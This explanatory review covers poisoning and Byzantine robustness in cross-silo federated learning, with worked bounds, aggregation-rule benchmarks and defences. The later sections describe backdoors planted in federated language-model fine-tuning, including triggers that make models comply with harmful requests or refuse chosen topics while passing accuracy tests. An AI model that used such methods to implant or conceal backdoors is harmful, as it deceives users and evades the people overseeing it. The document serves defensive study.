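Suppose ten hospitals train a model with a single parameter. The value that best fits the data is 0 at nine hospitals and 1 at the tenth. If the tenth hospital is honest and has unusual patients, the best value for the federation is the average, 0.1. If it is malicious and has invented its data, the best value for the honest hospitals is 0. The server receives the same updates in both cases, however many rounds of training it runs, so it has to give the same answer. The answer with the smallest worst-case error is 0.05, which is wrong by 0.05 either way.

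Karimireddy and colleagues turned this argument into a theorem. They describe data heterogeneity by $\zeta^2$, an upper limit on the average squared distance between an honest silo's gradient and the average honest gradient. If a share $\delta$ of the silos is malicious, no algorithm can guarantee a final model whose squared gradient is below

$$\frac{\delta\zeta^2}{4}$$

The gradient would be zero at the best possible model. In the ten-hospital example, $\delta$ and $\zeta^2$ are both 0.1, which gives 0.0025, or 0.05 squared.

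The theorem also sets a floor for the loss, the measure of error that training tries to minimise. The floor is proportional to $\delta\zeta^2/\mu$, where $\mu$ describes how sharply the loss curves upward around its minimum. The proof states the floor as $\delta\zeta^2/4\mu$, but the functions it uses give half that, $\delta\zeta^2/8\mu$. Either way, the floor rises with both the malicious share and the heterogeneity.

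A fixed limit such as $\zeta^2$ is often unrealistic. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, show that it fails even for least-squares regression, where the silos' gradients can drift apart without limit as the model moves away from the optimum. They let the disagreement grow with the average gradient:

$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i\in H}\lVert \nabla L_i - \nabla L_H\rVert^2 \le G^2 + B^2\,\lVert\nabla L_H\rVert^2$$

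$H$ is the set of honest silos, $\nabla L_i$ the gradient of silo $i$ and $\nabla L_H$ the honest average. $G^2$ limits the disagreement that remains when the average gradient is zero, and $B^2$ limits how fast it grows from there. With $f$ malicious silos among $K$, an algorithm can guarantee an excess loss of at most $\varepsilon$ only if

$$\frac{f}{K} < \frac{1}{2+B^2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \varepsilon \ \ge\ \frac{1}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{f}{K-(2+B^2)f}\cdot G^2$$

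The first condition gives the breakdown share, which is the share of malicious silos at which every guarantee disappears. In earlier theory this share was one half, which is correct only if $B$ is zero.

If one silo in ten is malicious, the first condition becomes $B^2 < 8$ and the error floor becomes $G^2/\big(8\mu(8-B^2)\big)$. When $G^2/\mu$ is 1, the excess loss is at least 0.016 for $B^2 = 0$, 0.031 for $B^2 = 4$ and 0.125 for $B^2 = 7$. Once $B^2$ reaches 8, no algorithm can guarantee any bound on the excess loss. The next table gives the same limits for other federations.

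| Malicious silos | Share | No guarantee once $B^2$ reaches | Error floor if $B^2=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 10% | 8 | $G^2/64\mu$ |
| 2 of 10 | 20% | 3 | $G^2/24\mu$ |
| 1 of 6 | 17% | 4 | $G^2/32\mu$ |
| 2 of 6 | 33% | 1 | $G^2/8\mu$ |
| 1 of 4 | 25% | 2 | $G^2/16\mu$ |

These are worst cases. For any given algorithm, there is some set of honest data with this much heterogeneity on which it does at least this badly, but a particular federation may do better. The theorem also assumes a loss with a single, bowl-shaped minimum, which neural networks don't have. For other losses, Allouah and colleagues derive a similar floor for the size of the gradient.

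Their experiment suggests that the lower breakdown share matters in practice. Ten honest participants each held images of only one handwritten digit, and one to nine malicious participants joined them. The trimmed mean, Krum, the median and the related geometric median all failed once the malicious share exceeded a quarter. A breakdown share of a quarter corresponds to a $B^2$ of 2. Hospitals' data overlap more than these participants' data did, so hospitals may tolerate a larger malicious share.

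A sufficiently large model may avoid the error floor. If it can fit every honest silo's data perfectly, all the honest gradients vanish at the same point, so $G$ is zero and the floor disappears. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training can then reach the optimum despite malicious silos, provided that $B^2$ is below $1/(60c\delta)$, where $c$ is a constant that depends on the aggregation rule. For one malicious silo in ten and $c=1$, that limit is only about 0.17. A perfect fit to the training data also doesn't ensure accurate predictions for new patients.

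### What an honest outlier loses

A robust rule can lower accuracy even when every silo is honest. Suppose five hospitals return +1 for a parameter and four return −1. The average is 0.11, near the midpoint, but the median is +1, the same as if the four hospitals had not taken part. If the same hospitals are in the minority in every round, the model may never learn from their patients.

Karimireddy and colleagues measured this loss with 20-odd simulated participants and no attacker. They made some handwritten digits up to 500 times as common as others and gave each participant examples of only one or a few digits. The first results column below gives the accuracy.

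| Aggregation rule | No attacker, rare digits | 5 of 25 copy an honest update |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 98.8% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 89.9% | 37.3% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.4% | 64.3% |
| Geometric median | 82.6% | 78.9% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 91.5% |

When all participants had similar data, every rule scored at least 97.7%. With dissimilar data, the median lost 17 points. The researchers explain that a model scoring below 90% has learned only the two or three most common digits. The test images were as unbalanced as the training images, which is why a model that fails almost completely on the rare digits can still score 80%. A comparable medical model would work for common conditions but fail for the rare disease that led the hospitals to cooperate.

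In the second experiment, all digits were equally common, but five malicious participants copied one honest participant's update. No filter can reject the copies without also rejecting the original. The copies gave that participant's data too much influence, and Krum and the two medians did worse than plain averaging.

Centred clipping did well in both tests. It is a form of norm bounding that limits each update's distance from a reference point $v$, a running guess at the honest average:

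$$\Delta = v + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\Delta_k - v)\,\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{\tau}{\lVert\Delta_k - v\rVert}\right)$$

Every silo keeps some influence on the model, even an unusual hospital. The proof holds when at most 10% of silos are malicious, which covers one silo in ten but not two in ten or one in four. The server must also choose $\tau$, and Karimireddy and colleagues leave open how to adjust it automatically.

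They propose a second remedy, bucketing, which averages the updates in small random groups before applying a robust rule. The averaging makes unusual updates less extreme. With groups of two, accuracy with the median rule rose from 80.4% to 95.6% in the test without attackers. But one malicious update spoils its whole group. With ten silos, two malicious ones can spoil two of the five groups. With four silos, a single malicious one spoils one of the two groups, which leaves no honest majority.

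### Measured losses

Robust rules can fail badly even with a modest number of participants. In *Fixing by Mixing*, Allouah and colleagues trained a model on handwritten digits across 17 participants with very uneven data, four of them malicious. Without an attack, the model reached 98% accuracy. Under the most damaging of five attacks, its best accuracy at any point was 10% with Krum (about the same as random guessing), 19% with the median and 27% with the trimmed mean. In a ten-hospital experiment by Tertulino and colleagues, the median withstood one or two hospitals that flipped labels, but that attack was much weaker and came from a smaller share of the silos.

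The same researchers obtained far better results with nearest neighbour mixing, which first replaces each update with the average of its $K-f$ nearest neighbours, itself included. Mixing raised the worst accuracies to 70% for Krum, 75% for the median and 79% for the trimmed mean. The best of these is still 19 points below the result without an attack. The case for mixing in a small federation rests on such experiments, because the proof gives only a weak guarantee there. With one malicious silo in ten, a coefficient of $\kappa$ before mixing is limited to $0.89(\kappa+1)$ afterwards, which is an improvement only if $\kappa$ was above 8.

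*XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) tested an attack in which malicious participants act independently and do not know which defence the server uses. These assumptions suit a cross-silo federation, where a malicious silo may have no accomplice. The table shows by how many percentage points the more damaging version of the attack lowered accuracy when 20% of the silos were malicious. Without an attack, accuracy ranged from 80% to 97%.

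| Aggregation rule | Activity sensors, 30 silos | Clothing images, 40 silos | CIFAR-10 photographs, 50 silos | Handwritten digits, 100 silos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 60.1 | 55.3 | 76.5 | 81.4 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 12.2 | 18.3 | 26.1 | 12.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 15.5 | 19.0 | 51.2 | 15.2 |
| Multi-Krum | 10.5 | 9.9 | 21.9 | 12.5 |
| FLAME | 56.2 | 67.5 | 67.5 | 79.2 |
| FLTrust | 1.8 | 1.8 | 8.8 | 7.4 |

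FedAvg's accuracy fell to 10% on CIFAR-10, no better than guessing among its ten categories. The simple robust rules prevented most of the damage on the sensor and digit data but still lost at least 10 points. FLAME, a more elaborate defence that groups updates by direction, clips them and adds noise, did little better than FedAvg. FLTrust, which compares each update with one that the server computes from its own trusted data, lost the least accuracy.

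Other attacks have caused larger losses. An older attack designed against specific aggregation rules lowered accuracy under median aggregation by 34.6 points on CIFAR-10, compared with 26.1 here. Another lowered accuracy under FLTrust by 10.1 points on the sensor data, compared with 1.8.

Mouri and colleagues also varied the share of malicious participants from 1% to 30% on the digits. Damage generally grew with the share. At 5%, their attack broke FLAME and four other defences, while earlier attacks needed 20% to be as effective. FLTrust still worked at 30%. For federations without trusted data, they recommend Multi-Krum, but only if fewer than 20% of participants are malicious. That limit allows for one malicious silo in ten, but not two in ten or one in four.

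Most of this evidence comes from conditions that favour robust rules. Only the sensor data was naturally divided by person. The researchers split the other three datasets evenly, which made honest updates unusually alike. In a separate test on customers' purchases, the attack lowered accuracy by fewer points when the data was split less evenly, but only because the model was less accurate before the attack.

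Mouri and colleagues reject the conclusion of Shejwalkar and colleagues that plain averaging protects real systems well enough. Mouri's measurements show that averaging fails badly once an attacker controls a fifth of the updates, but not how often an attacker gains that much control, which is a large part of Shejwalkar's argument.

### Checking updates against trusted data

The impossibility argument depends on the server having nothing but the updates. A server with its own reliable examples can sometimes distinguish an unusual hospital from a malicious one. FLTrust uses such a collection, called a root dataset. In each round the server trains on it to produce an update $\Delta_0$ and gives every silo a trust score:

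$$t_k = \max\big(0,\ \cos(\Delta_k,\Delta_0)\big)$$

The cosine is 1 if the two updates point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and negative if they point in opposing directions. The server then rescales each update to the norm of its own and averages them by trust:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\sum_k t_k}\sum_{k} t_k\,\frac{\lVert\Delta_0\rVert}{\lVert\Delta_k\rVert}\,\Delta_k$$

An update that points backwards gets no weight, and a silo can't gain influence by sending a huge update or overstating how much data it holds.

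FLTrust is less reliable than the *XFED* results suggest. *FedGraM* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested it on CIFAR-10 with 50 silos that all took part in every round. By default, five of the silos (10%) were malicious. The table shows the lowest accuracy across four attacks as the silos' data became less alike.

| Aggregation rule | Similar data | Moderately different | Very different |
|---|---|---|---|
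| FedAvg | 13.1% | 15.7% | 13.8% |
| Norm bounding | 28.7% | 17.3% | 13.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 76.2% | 73.4% | 50.1% |
| FLTrust | 17.0% | 16.6% | 14.8% |
| FedGraM | 78.7% | 76.3% | 67.9% |

Each figure is the best accuracy the model reached during training, so the final model may have been worse. With the trimmed mean, accuracy was 26 points lower when the participants' data were very different than when they were similar, as expected from the theory. Norm bounding failed because the attackers could push the model in the same direction for 1,000 rounds while staying within the limit each time.

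FLTrust did well against three of the attacks on CIFAR-10, with accuracies between 63% and 80%, but its accuracy collapsed under the fourth, Min-Sum. On a dataset of house numbers, the same attack reduced accuracy to about 20%, the score of a model that always answers with the most common digit. Mouri and colleagues also tested Min-Sum against FLTrust on CIFAR-10, using 50 silos. Accuracy fell by only 6.9 points, even though there were twice as many malicious silos as in the first experiment. The two experiments used different neural networks and may have differed in the root dataset or the details of the attack. Until someone explains the discrepancy, a federation should test FLTrust on its own model before relying on it.

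Wu and colleagues' method, FedGraM, needs only one trusted example per category. The server runs these examples through every silo's model and measures how well the model's internal representations separate the categories. It then discards the 30% of models that separate them worst and averages the rest. In a federation of ten, this excludes three silos in every round, even if all ten are honest. The researchers also designed an attack specifically against FedGraM, which reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to between 22% and 41% in a simulation of 500 devices. Applying the trimmed mean to the remaining models raised accuracy to between 66% and 72%.

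Both methods require data that the server may not have. Mouri and colleagues object that a root dataset violates a basic principle of federated learning, that the server stores no participant's data. They still recommend FLTrust where such data can be collected. Wu and colleagues suggest that one of the data owners could act as the server, or that all members could contribute to a small shared collection. Either is easier for ten hospitals than for a million phones. The first option makes one hospital's patients the standard for everyone, and the second lets a malicious member contribute false examples.

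The trusted data also has to resemble the federation's patients. In Mouri and colleagues' test on customers' purchases, making the categories in the trusted data less balanced lowered FLTrust's accuracy from 73.9% to 61.9%. A children's hospital would probably receive low trust scores from a server whose examples all came from adults. When hospitals join a federation because each has too few cases of a rare disease, a balanced set of confirmed cases may not exist outside those hospitals.

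## Can one silo plant a backdoor that accuracy tests miss?

One silo can plant such a backdoor if the server averages the updates, and some robust aggregation rules don't stop it either. A backdoored model's outputs on ordinary inputs are much like a clean model's, so it gets nearly the usual score on a test made of ordinary inputs. Planting a backdoor also takes less influence than lowering accuracy in general, because honest silos have few examples that would correct the backdoor.

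### Why honest updates push back so little

Suppose one parameter of the X-ray model matters only when an image contains a small bright square. At 0 the square has no effect, and at 1 the model labels every X-ray with the square as healthy. In each round, training at the malicious hospital sets the parameter to 1, while training at the nine honest hospitals shrinks it by a fraction $r$. If all ten have equal weight, the shared value $b$ follows

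$$b_{t+1} = 0.1 + 0.9\,(1-r)\,b_t$$

and settles at $0.1/(0.1+0.9r)$.

In these examples, the malicious hospital has a weight of 10%. Honest training quickly corrects an error in a parameter that ordinary X-rays depend on. If it corrects the whole error in one round, $r$ is 1 and the value settles at 0.1, a tenth of the way to the attacker's goal. If the honest hospitals have no images with the square, $r$ is close to 0. At $r = 0.01$ the value settles at 0.92, and at $r = 0$ it passes 0.9 after 22 rounds and keeps rising.

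Real networks use the same parameters for many purposes, so honest training always disturbs a backdoor a little. If the trigger is a square, a model that recognises pneumonia well may still recognise it when the square is present. Honest training disturbs the backdoor much more if the trigger occurs in honest data. For example, if the trigger is a make of scanner and three honest hospitals own one, their correctly labelled images train the model against the backdoor.

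Accuracy tests can miss a backdoor because the test images, like the honest data, rarely contain the trigger. If one test image in 10,000 contains it, a backdoor that works every time lowers the measured accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points. In *STAIN-FL*, the surveillance federation with one compromised agency, sparse attacks lowered accuracy on clean inputs by an average of 1.66% under FedAvg. At its peak, the backdoor worked on an average of 56.7% of triggered inputs, and on 77.1% when the attacks were continuous.

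### Success rate and persistence

The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's answer. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, leave out inputs for which that answer is correct anyway:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \Pr\big[f(x \oplus g) = y^{*} \,\big|\, y \neq y^{*}\big]$$

Here $x \oplus g$ is the input $x$ with the trigger $g$ added, $y$ is the correct answer and $y^{*}$ is the answer the attacker wants. For the X-ray model, the formula gives the share of pneumonia images that the model labels healthy when the square is added. This share should be compared with the share it labels healthy without the square. If the model misses 90 of 100 pneumonia cases with the square and 8 without it, the square accounts for 82 of the misses.

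An average over all silos can hide the damage at some of them. In *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning*, Lai, Khalil and colleagues (2025) compromised 0.5% of the clients in simulated networks where each client adapts the shared model to its own data. The backdoor worked more than 70% of the time at 15% of the honest clients, mainly those whose data resembled the attackers'. In a hospital federation, the worst-affected members might likewise be those whose patients resemble the malicious hospital's.

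Persistence is the success rate a given number of rounds after the last malicious update, with only honest training in between. It matters when a hospital evicts an intruder or an issuer revokes a stolen credential. In the one-parameter example, the value shrinks by the fraction $r$ each round once the malicious updates stop, so it halves about every seven rounds at $r = 0.1$ and every 69 rounds at $r = 0.01$.

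Many published success rates don't measure whether a backdoor persists after the attack ends. Lian and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of backdoors planted by several clients together and found that 12 report no period of purely honest training. They call success during an attack "exposure", because the attacker is still renewing the backdoor. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a software suite for comparing attacks and defences, instead continues honest training for 300 rounds after the attack.

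Some backdoors can persist after the attack stops. In *STAIN-FL*, success rates above 40% then fell quickly, but lower rates lasted for hundreds of rounds. In the most persistent case, a sparse attack under FedAvg, the rate never settled below 20% during 919 further rounds. Removing the malicious silo and continuing to train may therefore weaken a backdoor without eliminating it.

### Four attackers, or one attacker four times

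Researchers had long reported that a backdoor works better when several clients each train on a piece of the trigger. But they usually compared four attackers who each had a piece with one attacker who had the whole trigger, which changed both the number of attackers and how the trigger was divided. Lian and colleagues separated these two factors in 875 paired runs, which shared the same clients, data and random choices but differed in one factor or the other.

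In the main experiments, the server drew ten of 100 clients each round and averaged their updates with equal weight. Adding attackers who all used the whole trigger raised the backdoor's success rate in every comparison. The average gain ranged from 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points, depending on the images, the network and when success was measured. The largest gains came with 14 attackers; with four, gains ranged from 7.5 to 64.6 points. Dividing the trigger among the same attackers changed the success rate by −16.5 to +18.5 points when there was equal opportunity to tune the training for both versions.

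More attackers also send more malicious updates, so the gain might come from the number of updates rather than the number of attackers. A smaller experiment on CIFAR-10 photographs tested this with attackers who enlarged their updates. Right after the attack, every version had a success rate of 90% to 98%. After 100 rounds of honest training, the rate for four attackers who each contributed once was 22.8 points higher than for one attacker who contributed once. The rate for one attacker who contributed four times was within 6.1 points of the rate for the four attackers.

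This is a problem for cross-silo learning, where every member contributes in every round. In Lian and colleagues' 200-round attacks, the server selected each client about 20 times, so four attackers together sent about 80 malicious updates and 14 sent about 280. Each update made up a tenth of that round's average. One malicious hospital in a federation of ten equal members would send 200 updates of the same weight over 200 rounds, two and a half times as many as the four attackers. By this measure, a single malicious silo is closer to a group of attackers than to the lone attacker in most experiments.

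Lian and colleagues did not simulate a cross-silo federation, so extending their results from sampled clients to a permanent silo is an inference. Their triggers were patches on small images, their server used FedAvg except in separate tests of defences, and each comparison rests on five random repetitions. They also tuned the attackers' local training for the group of four and kept those settings for the lone attacker, so the results may understate what one attacker can do.

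Standard filters did fairly well against these attacks. On simple greyscale images, Multi-Krum, FLAME and FLTrust kept the success rate of four attackers below 3%. On CIFAR-10, the rates were 9%, 28% and 21% respectively, compared with 71% when the defence was to clip the updates and add noise. But the attackers did not try to adapt to the filters, and a silo that stays throughout training has time to do so.

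### Large deviations and small ones

Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hammer and Anvil*, offer an explanation of why so many defences fail against an attacker who adapts. They describe an attack by its deviation $\delta$, the distance between the average update expected from honest clients and the average expected from malicious ones:

$$\delta = \big\lVert\, \mathbb{E}[\bar{\Delta}_{\text{honest}}] - \mathbb{E}[\bar{\Delta}_{\text{malicious}}] \,\big\rVert$$

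A robust aggregation rule works best when the malicious update's deviation $\delta$ is large, because the update then stands out from the honest majority. When $\delta$ is small, the rule cannot reject the malicious update without also rejecting honest members' updates. Each rule therefore has some deviation $\delta_1$ above which it stops the backdoor.

Fine-tuning on clean data, by contrast, is reliable only when the backdoor has changed the parameters by less than some deviation $\delta_2$. After combining the updates, the server trains the model a little further on a small set of examples it trusts, which moves the parameters toward those that the trusted data alone would produce. A short correction removes a backdoor that has changed the parameters only slightly, but a larger change needs a larger correction, which also erases what the model has learned from the silos.

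With both defences in place, an attack can succeed only if its deviation lies between $\delta_2$ and $\delta_1$. If $\delta_2$ is at least as large as $\delta_1$, no such deviation exists. Fenaux and colleagues conjecture that some pairs of defences achieve this, and their evidence is experimental.

They designed attacks on 13 defences and tested seven of them on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients. Their attacker knew the aggregation rule, its settings and every honest update in the round before sending its own. They counted a defence as broken once the attack's success rate reached 50%. Four or fewer malicious clients could break each of the seven, and a single one could break three. They expect the other six to fail as well, because those defences contain or resemble the ones they broke.

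| Defence | Malicious clients needed to break it alone | Needed with fine-tuning added | Success rate with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 1 | More than 8 | 26.9% |
| FLAME | 2 | More than 8 | 13.7% |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | More than 8 | 35.5% |
| Norm bounding | 1 | 4 | 67.9% |
| Median of means | 2 | 2 | 84.7% |
| Fine-tuning alone | 1 | – | – |

Multi-Metrics scores each update by three measures of distance and keeps the best 30%. Median of means combines bucketing with the median. For the three combinations in which the defence held, the last column gives the success rate with eight malicious clients. For the others, it gives the success rate with the number of malicious clients that broke the defence.

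The three successful combinations also worked on handwritten digits and when the clients' photographs were less alike. They kept the success rate of four older, non-adaptive attacks at about 4% or less in 11 of 12 tests, even when eight of the twenty clients were malicious. These results are encouraging for a federation of ten silos with one malicious member, which is a much smaller share.

These results are less reassuring for a hospital that wants no backdoor at all. Under the 50% threshold, Multi-Metrics with fine-tuning counts as undefeated, although more than a third of triggered images still produced the attacker's answer. The defences also reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs. With eight malicious clients, it was 85% without a defence and between 75% and 80% with the three combinations.

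An attack designed against an aggregation rule and fine-tuning together might succeed where those tested by Fenaux and colleagues failed. They tested the combinations with attacks designed for the aggregation rules, arguing that the best attack on a rule is also the best attack on the rule with fine-tuning added. That follows if deviation alone determines whether fine-tuning removes a backdoor. But two updates that deviate equally can change different parameters, and fine-tuning may undo one change more easily than the other.

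Their attacker, however, had more information than a real silo usually gets. A malicious hospital doesn't normally see the others' updates before it sends its own. But in a small federation that uses plain averaging, it can learn a good deal about them afterwards, because subtracting its own contribution from the change in the shared model leaves the weighted sum of the other members' updates.

### Where would the clean data come from?

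The combined defence needs examples that the server can trust. Fenaux and colleagues used 2,000 photographs, which was 4% of the training data and slightly fewer than the average client held. Adding more brought little benefit. They suggest that the examples could come from a trusted member that runs the server and uses its own data, from public data, or from people who agree to share their records.

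The experiments do not show whether the number of images or their share of the data matters. For ten hospitals with 1,000 X-rays each, 4% would be 400 images, but 2,000 would be all the data from two hospitals. A very small set may not be enough, since the backdoors stayed in place when Lian and colleagues tried ordinary fine-tuning with 100 clean images. This comparison is only suggestive because the two procedures differ in more than the number of images. Fenaux and colleagues also found that an existing fine-tuning method designed for central training often destroyed federated models until they limited the size of each training step.

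It is also hard to know when to stop, because the server doesn't know the trigger and so cannot track the success rate. In the tests by Fenaux and colleagues, the point with the best accuracy on ordinary images was also the best point at which the success rate stayed below 50%. A federation could therefore stop where accuracy on ordinary images is highest, though the evidence for this rule comes only from CIFAR-10.

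Like Mouri and colleagues, Dao and colleagues object on principle to keeping clean data at the server. That objection would not apply if a hospital ran the server with its own records, but the other members would then depend on that hospital's security. If an intruder controlled the server, the "clean" data might pair the trigger with the false label, and fine-tuning would then strengthen the backdoor.

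Like FLTrust, fine-tuning needs examples that resemble every member's patients. Fenaux and colleagues assume the server has them. Fine-tuning on one adult hospital's records could erase part of what a children's hospital had contributed, and a test on those records would not reveal the loss.

### Fine-tuning a shared language model

Organisations can also use federated learning to adapt an existing language model. In federated instruction tuning, each silo trains the model on its own examples of requests and good answers. The silos usually keep the original parameters fixed and train a small set of new ones, called a LoRA adapter, so an update contains only changes to the adapter. The experiments below used open models with about 7 billion parameters, which are far less capable than today's leading models.

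Poisoned examples can enter federated training without a malicious silo, because companies often collect data from users, contractors or public datasets. In *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026) simulated ten honest clients whose question-and-answer data contained poisoned examples. When 10% of every client's data was poisoned, the backdoor's success rate was between 93% and 99.5%. At 2%, it still exceeded 70%, and accuracy on clean questions barely changed.

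When only one client was affected, with 10% of its data poisoned, the backdoor's success rate stayed below 1%. With four such clients, it exceeded 60%. This was about as successful as poisoning 2% of the data at each of ten clients, but it took twice as many poisoned examples. The backdoor's success therefore depends on how the poisoned examples are spread across silos as well as on their total number.

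Zhao, Hu and Liu explain this by splitting the update of an affected client into parts:

$$\Delta_k \approx (1-\lambda)\,\Delta_k^{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\Delta_k^{\text{backdoor}} + \varepsilon_k$$

Here $\lambda$ is the effective share of the backdoor in the update, and $\varepsilon_k$ is noise. The backdoor parts point in nearly the same direction at every affected client, so they add up when the server averages the updates, while the noise partly cancels. If one of ten clients is affected, the average keeps a tenth of its backdoor part, rising to the full amount if all ten are affected.

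The backdoor part also changes over time. It grows quickly in the early rounds, peaks while the model is learning the link between trigger and answer, and then fades. Once the model reliably gives the attacker's answer, the poisoned examples produce almost no error and so almost no further change, and updates from affected clients look like everyone else's. A federation that starts inspecting updates late in training may therefore find nothing unusual, even though the backdoor is already in the model.

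A silo that deliberately poisons the model can do much more harm than one with a few bad examples. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) trained Llama 2 with ten clients per round, and malicious clients taught the model to refuse requests about a chosen topic. With 10% of clients malicious, the model refused 58.75% of requests on that topic when those clients poisoned only their data, and 66.25% when they also altered their training. It refused fewer than 10% of requests on other topics, and its helpfulness score hardly changed.

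Several differences could explain the gap between 58.75% and less than 1%. The malicious clients trained on a dataset built for the attack and made ten passes over it per round, while the affected client of Zhao, Hu and Liu had 90% clean data and made one pass. Refusal may also have been easy to teach because Llama 2 had already learned to refuse harmful requests. So the result below 1% is reassuring about a single silo with some contaminated data, but not about one that an attacker controls.

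*FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a setting close to cross-silo, with ten clients that all took part in every round. Up to four were malicious, and half of their data was poisoned. Under plain averaging, a trigger produced hostile answers in 44% to 92% of tests for Llama 2, 18% to 52% for Qwen2.5 and 7% to 38% for Mistral, depending on the attack.

These backdoors may have been easy to notice. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, and a model that guessed at random among 32,000 possible word pieces would score 32,000. The averaged model in *FedGraph* scored about 256,000, so it could no longer write normal text, and any routine test would have revealed this. The experiment shows that malicious clients can make a trigger work, but it is poor evidence that they can do so unnoticed.

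### Defending language models

The evidence on filters conflicts. In *FedGraph*, FLAME caught 16% of the malicious updates and rejected half of the honest ones. FreqFed, which looks for groups of similar updates after converting them into frequencies, caught 23% and rejected 52%. Discarding updates at random would have worked better. But Zhao, Hu and Liu report that FreqFed and Krum kept the attack's success rate near zero as long as fewer than half of the clients had poisoned data. Their clients' data were alike, which makes odd updates easier to spot, while the clients in *FedGraph* had texts of different lengths. This may explain the different results, but neither study isolates the cause.

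The *FedGraph* defence flags updates that are too similar, because clients that share a backdoor push the model in the same direction, while honest clients with different data produce more varied updates. It caught 95.5% of malicious updates and rejected 2.3% of honest ones, but these rates come from tests with groups of attackers. A lone malicious silo has no accomplice whose updates would match its own. The method is therefore promising against a shared supplier or colluding members, but unproven against a single malicious silo, which is the greatest concern for a small federation.

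It is also unclear whether differences between honest silos help the attacker. Lai and colleagues argue that they do, because scattered honest updates do less to counteract the attacker's consistent ones. Chen, Xu and colleagues draw the same conclusion, but in their measurements under plain averaging, the attack succeeded less often with the most uneven data (a mean of 56%) than with nearly even data (73%).

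When the silos are honest but their data may be poisoned, each can check its own examples before training. *ProtegoFed* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has each silo compute how every example would change the model and group examples with similar effects. The silo sends the server a summary of its main group, and the server compares these summaries to help silos whose own data are mostly poisoned. This method found 92% to 100% of the poisoned examples without any clean data at the server. An existing filter that worked well in central training found fewer than half of them on Llama when each silo ran it alone. A malicious silo could skip the check, so the federation would still need a defence against harmful updates.

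The server can also use a language model to generate clean data. *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (2024) considers malicious clients that weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests. After training, the server generates examples of safe answers and fine-tunes the shared model on them. This repair needs no records from any silo and worked in the paper's experiments. It suits behaviour that the server can describe in advance, such as refusing dangerous requests, but it is harder to generate examples that cover an unknown trigger.

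Further training on unrelated data can be a weak remedy. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* fine-tuned a poisoned Llama 2 adapter on 1,000 examples about cricket. After 150 passes, the model still refused between 19% and 27% of requests on the four targeted topics.

### Do 250 documents suffice in a federation?

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that a fixed amount of poison remained effective as models and datasets grew. The models were trained from scratch in one place and had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, with proportionally more text for the larger ones. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger, while 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

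The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues taught Llama 3.1 to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success rate. The model still refused harmful requests without the trigger and scored about as well as before on standard tests of ability, so those tests would have missed the backdoor.

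Part of this should also apply to a federation. A silo's local training is ordinary training on one dataset, so a large hospital cannot assume that its many clean records will cancel the effect of a few hundred poisoned ones. If all members buy the same poisoned dataset, their updates contain the same backdoor, and averaging does not dilute it.

Averaging dilutes a backdoor from a single silo. In central training, each step on a poisoned example changes the model directly. In a federation of ten equal silos, only a tenth of each silo's local change reaches the shared model, and the next round starts from that diluted version. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned examples to learn a backdoor. If so, the number of rounds and local steps per round could matter as much as the number of poisoned documents.

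Those experiments all used central training, so they give no minimum number of poisoned documents for a federation. The federated studies did not test whether that number stays constant as models grow from 7 billion parameters to the sizes now in use, or measure how much extra honest members help. Going from 10 to 40 equal silos would cut one silo's weight from 10% to 2.5%, and adding clean text in central training does not dilute the poison in this way.

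## Do differences in training speed help a malicious silo?

They can, if the server uses updates as they arrive. A silo that finishes early then contributes more often than the others, and the mixture of old and new updates makes a bad one harder to recognise. Most of this advantage disappears if the server waits for every silo and gives each the same amount of work, but the fast silos then stand idle.

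### Three training schedules

In synchronous training, the server waits for all silos before it combines their updates, so each round takes as long as the slowest silo needs. In asynchronous training, the server applies each update when it arrives and sends the new model back only to that silo. In semi-asynchronous training, the server collects updates in a buffer and combines them when the buffer is full or a set time has passed.

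Without a common start, silos train on different versions of the model. An update's staleness is how many versions behind it is when the server uses it. Suppose a fast hospital takes two hours to produce an update, a slow one takes five, and the fast hospital's update arrives just before the slow one's at hour 10. Under the asynchronous schedule, the first ten hours look like this:

| Hour | Sender | Version it trained on | Current version | Staleness |
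|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Fast | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Fast | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | Slow | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | Fast | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 8 | Fast | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | Fast | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 10 | Slow | 3 | 6 | 3 |

The next table gives the totals after 30 hours. In the semi-asynchronous case, the server empties its buffer every three hours.

| Schedule | Updates from the fast hospital | Updates from the slow hospital | Fast hospital's share |
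|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 6 | 6 | 50% |
| Asynchronous | 15 | 6 | 71% |
| Semi-asynchronous | 10 | 5 | 67% |

The 67% figure understates the fast hospital's influence. Half of the buffers contain only its update, which then determines the whole change to the model. If the server averages the updates in each buffer, the fast hospital has 75% of the total weight, more than under the asynchronous schedule.

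### More updates, or larger ones

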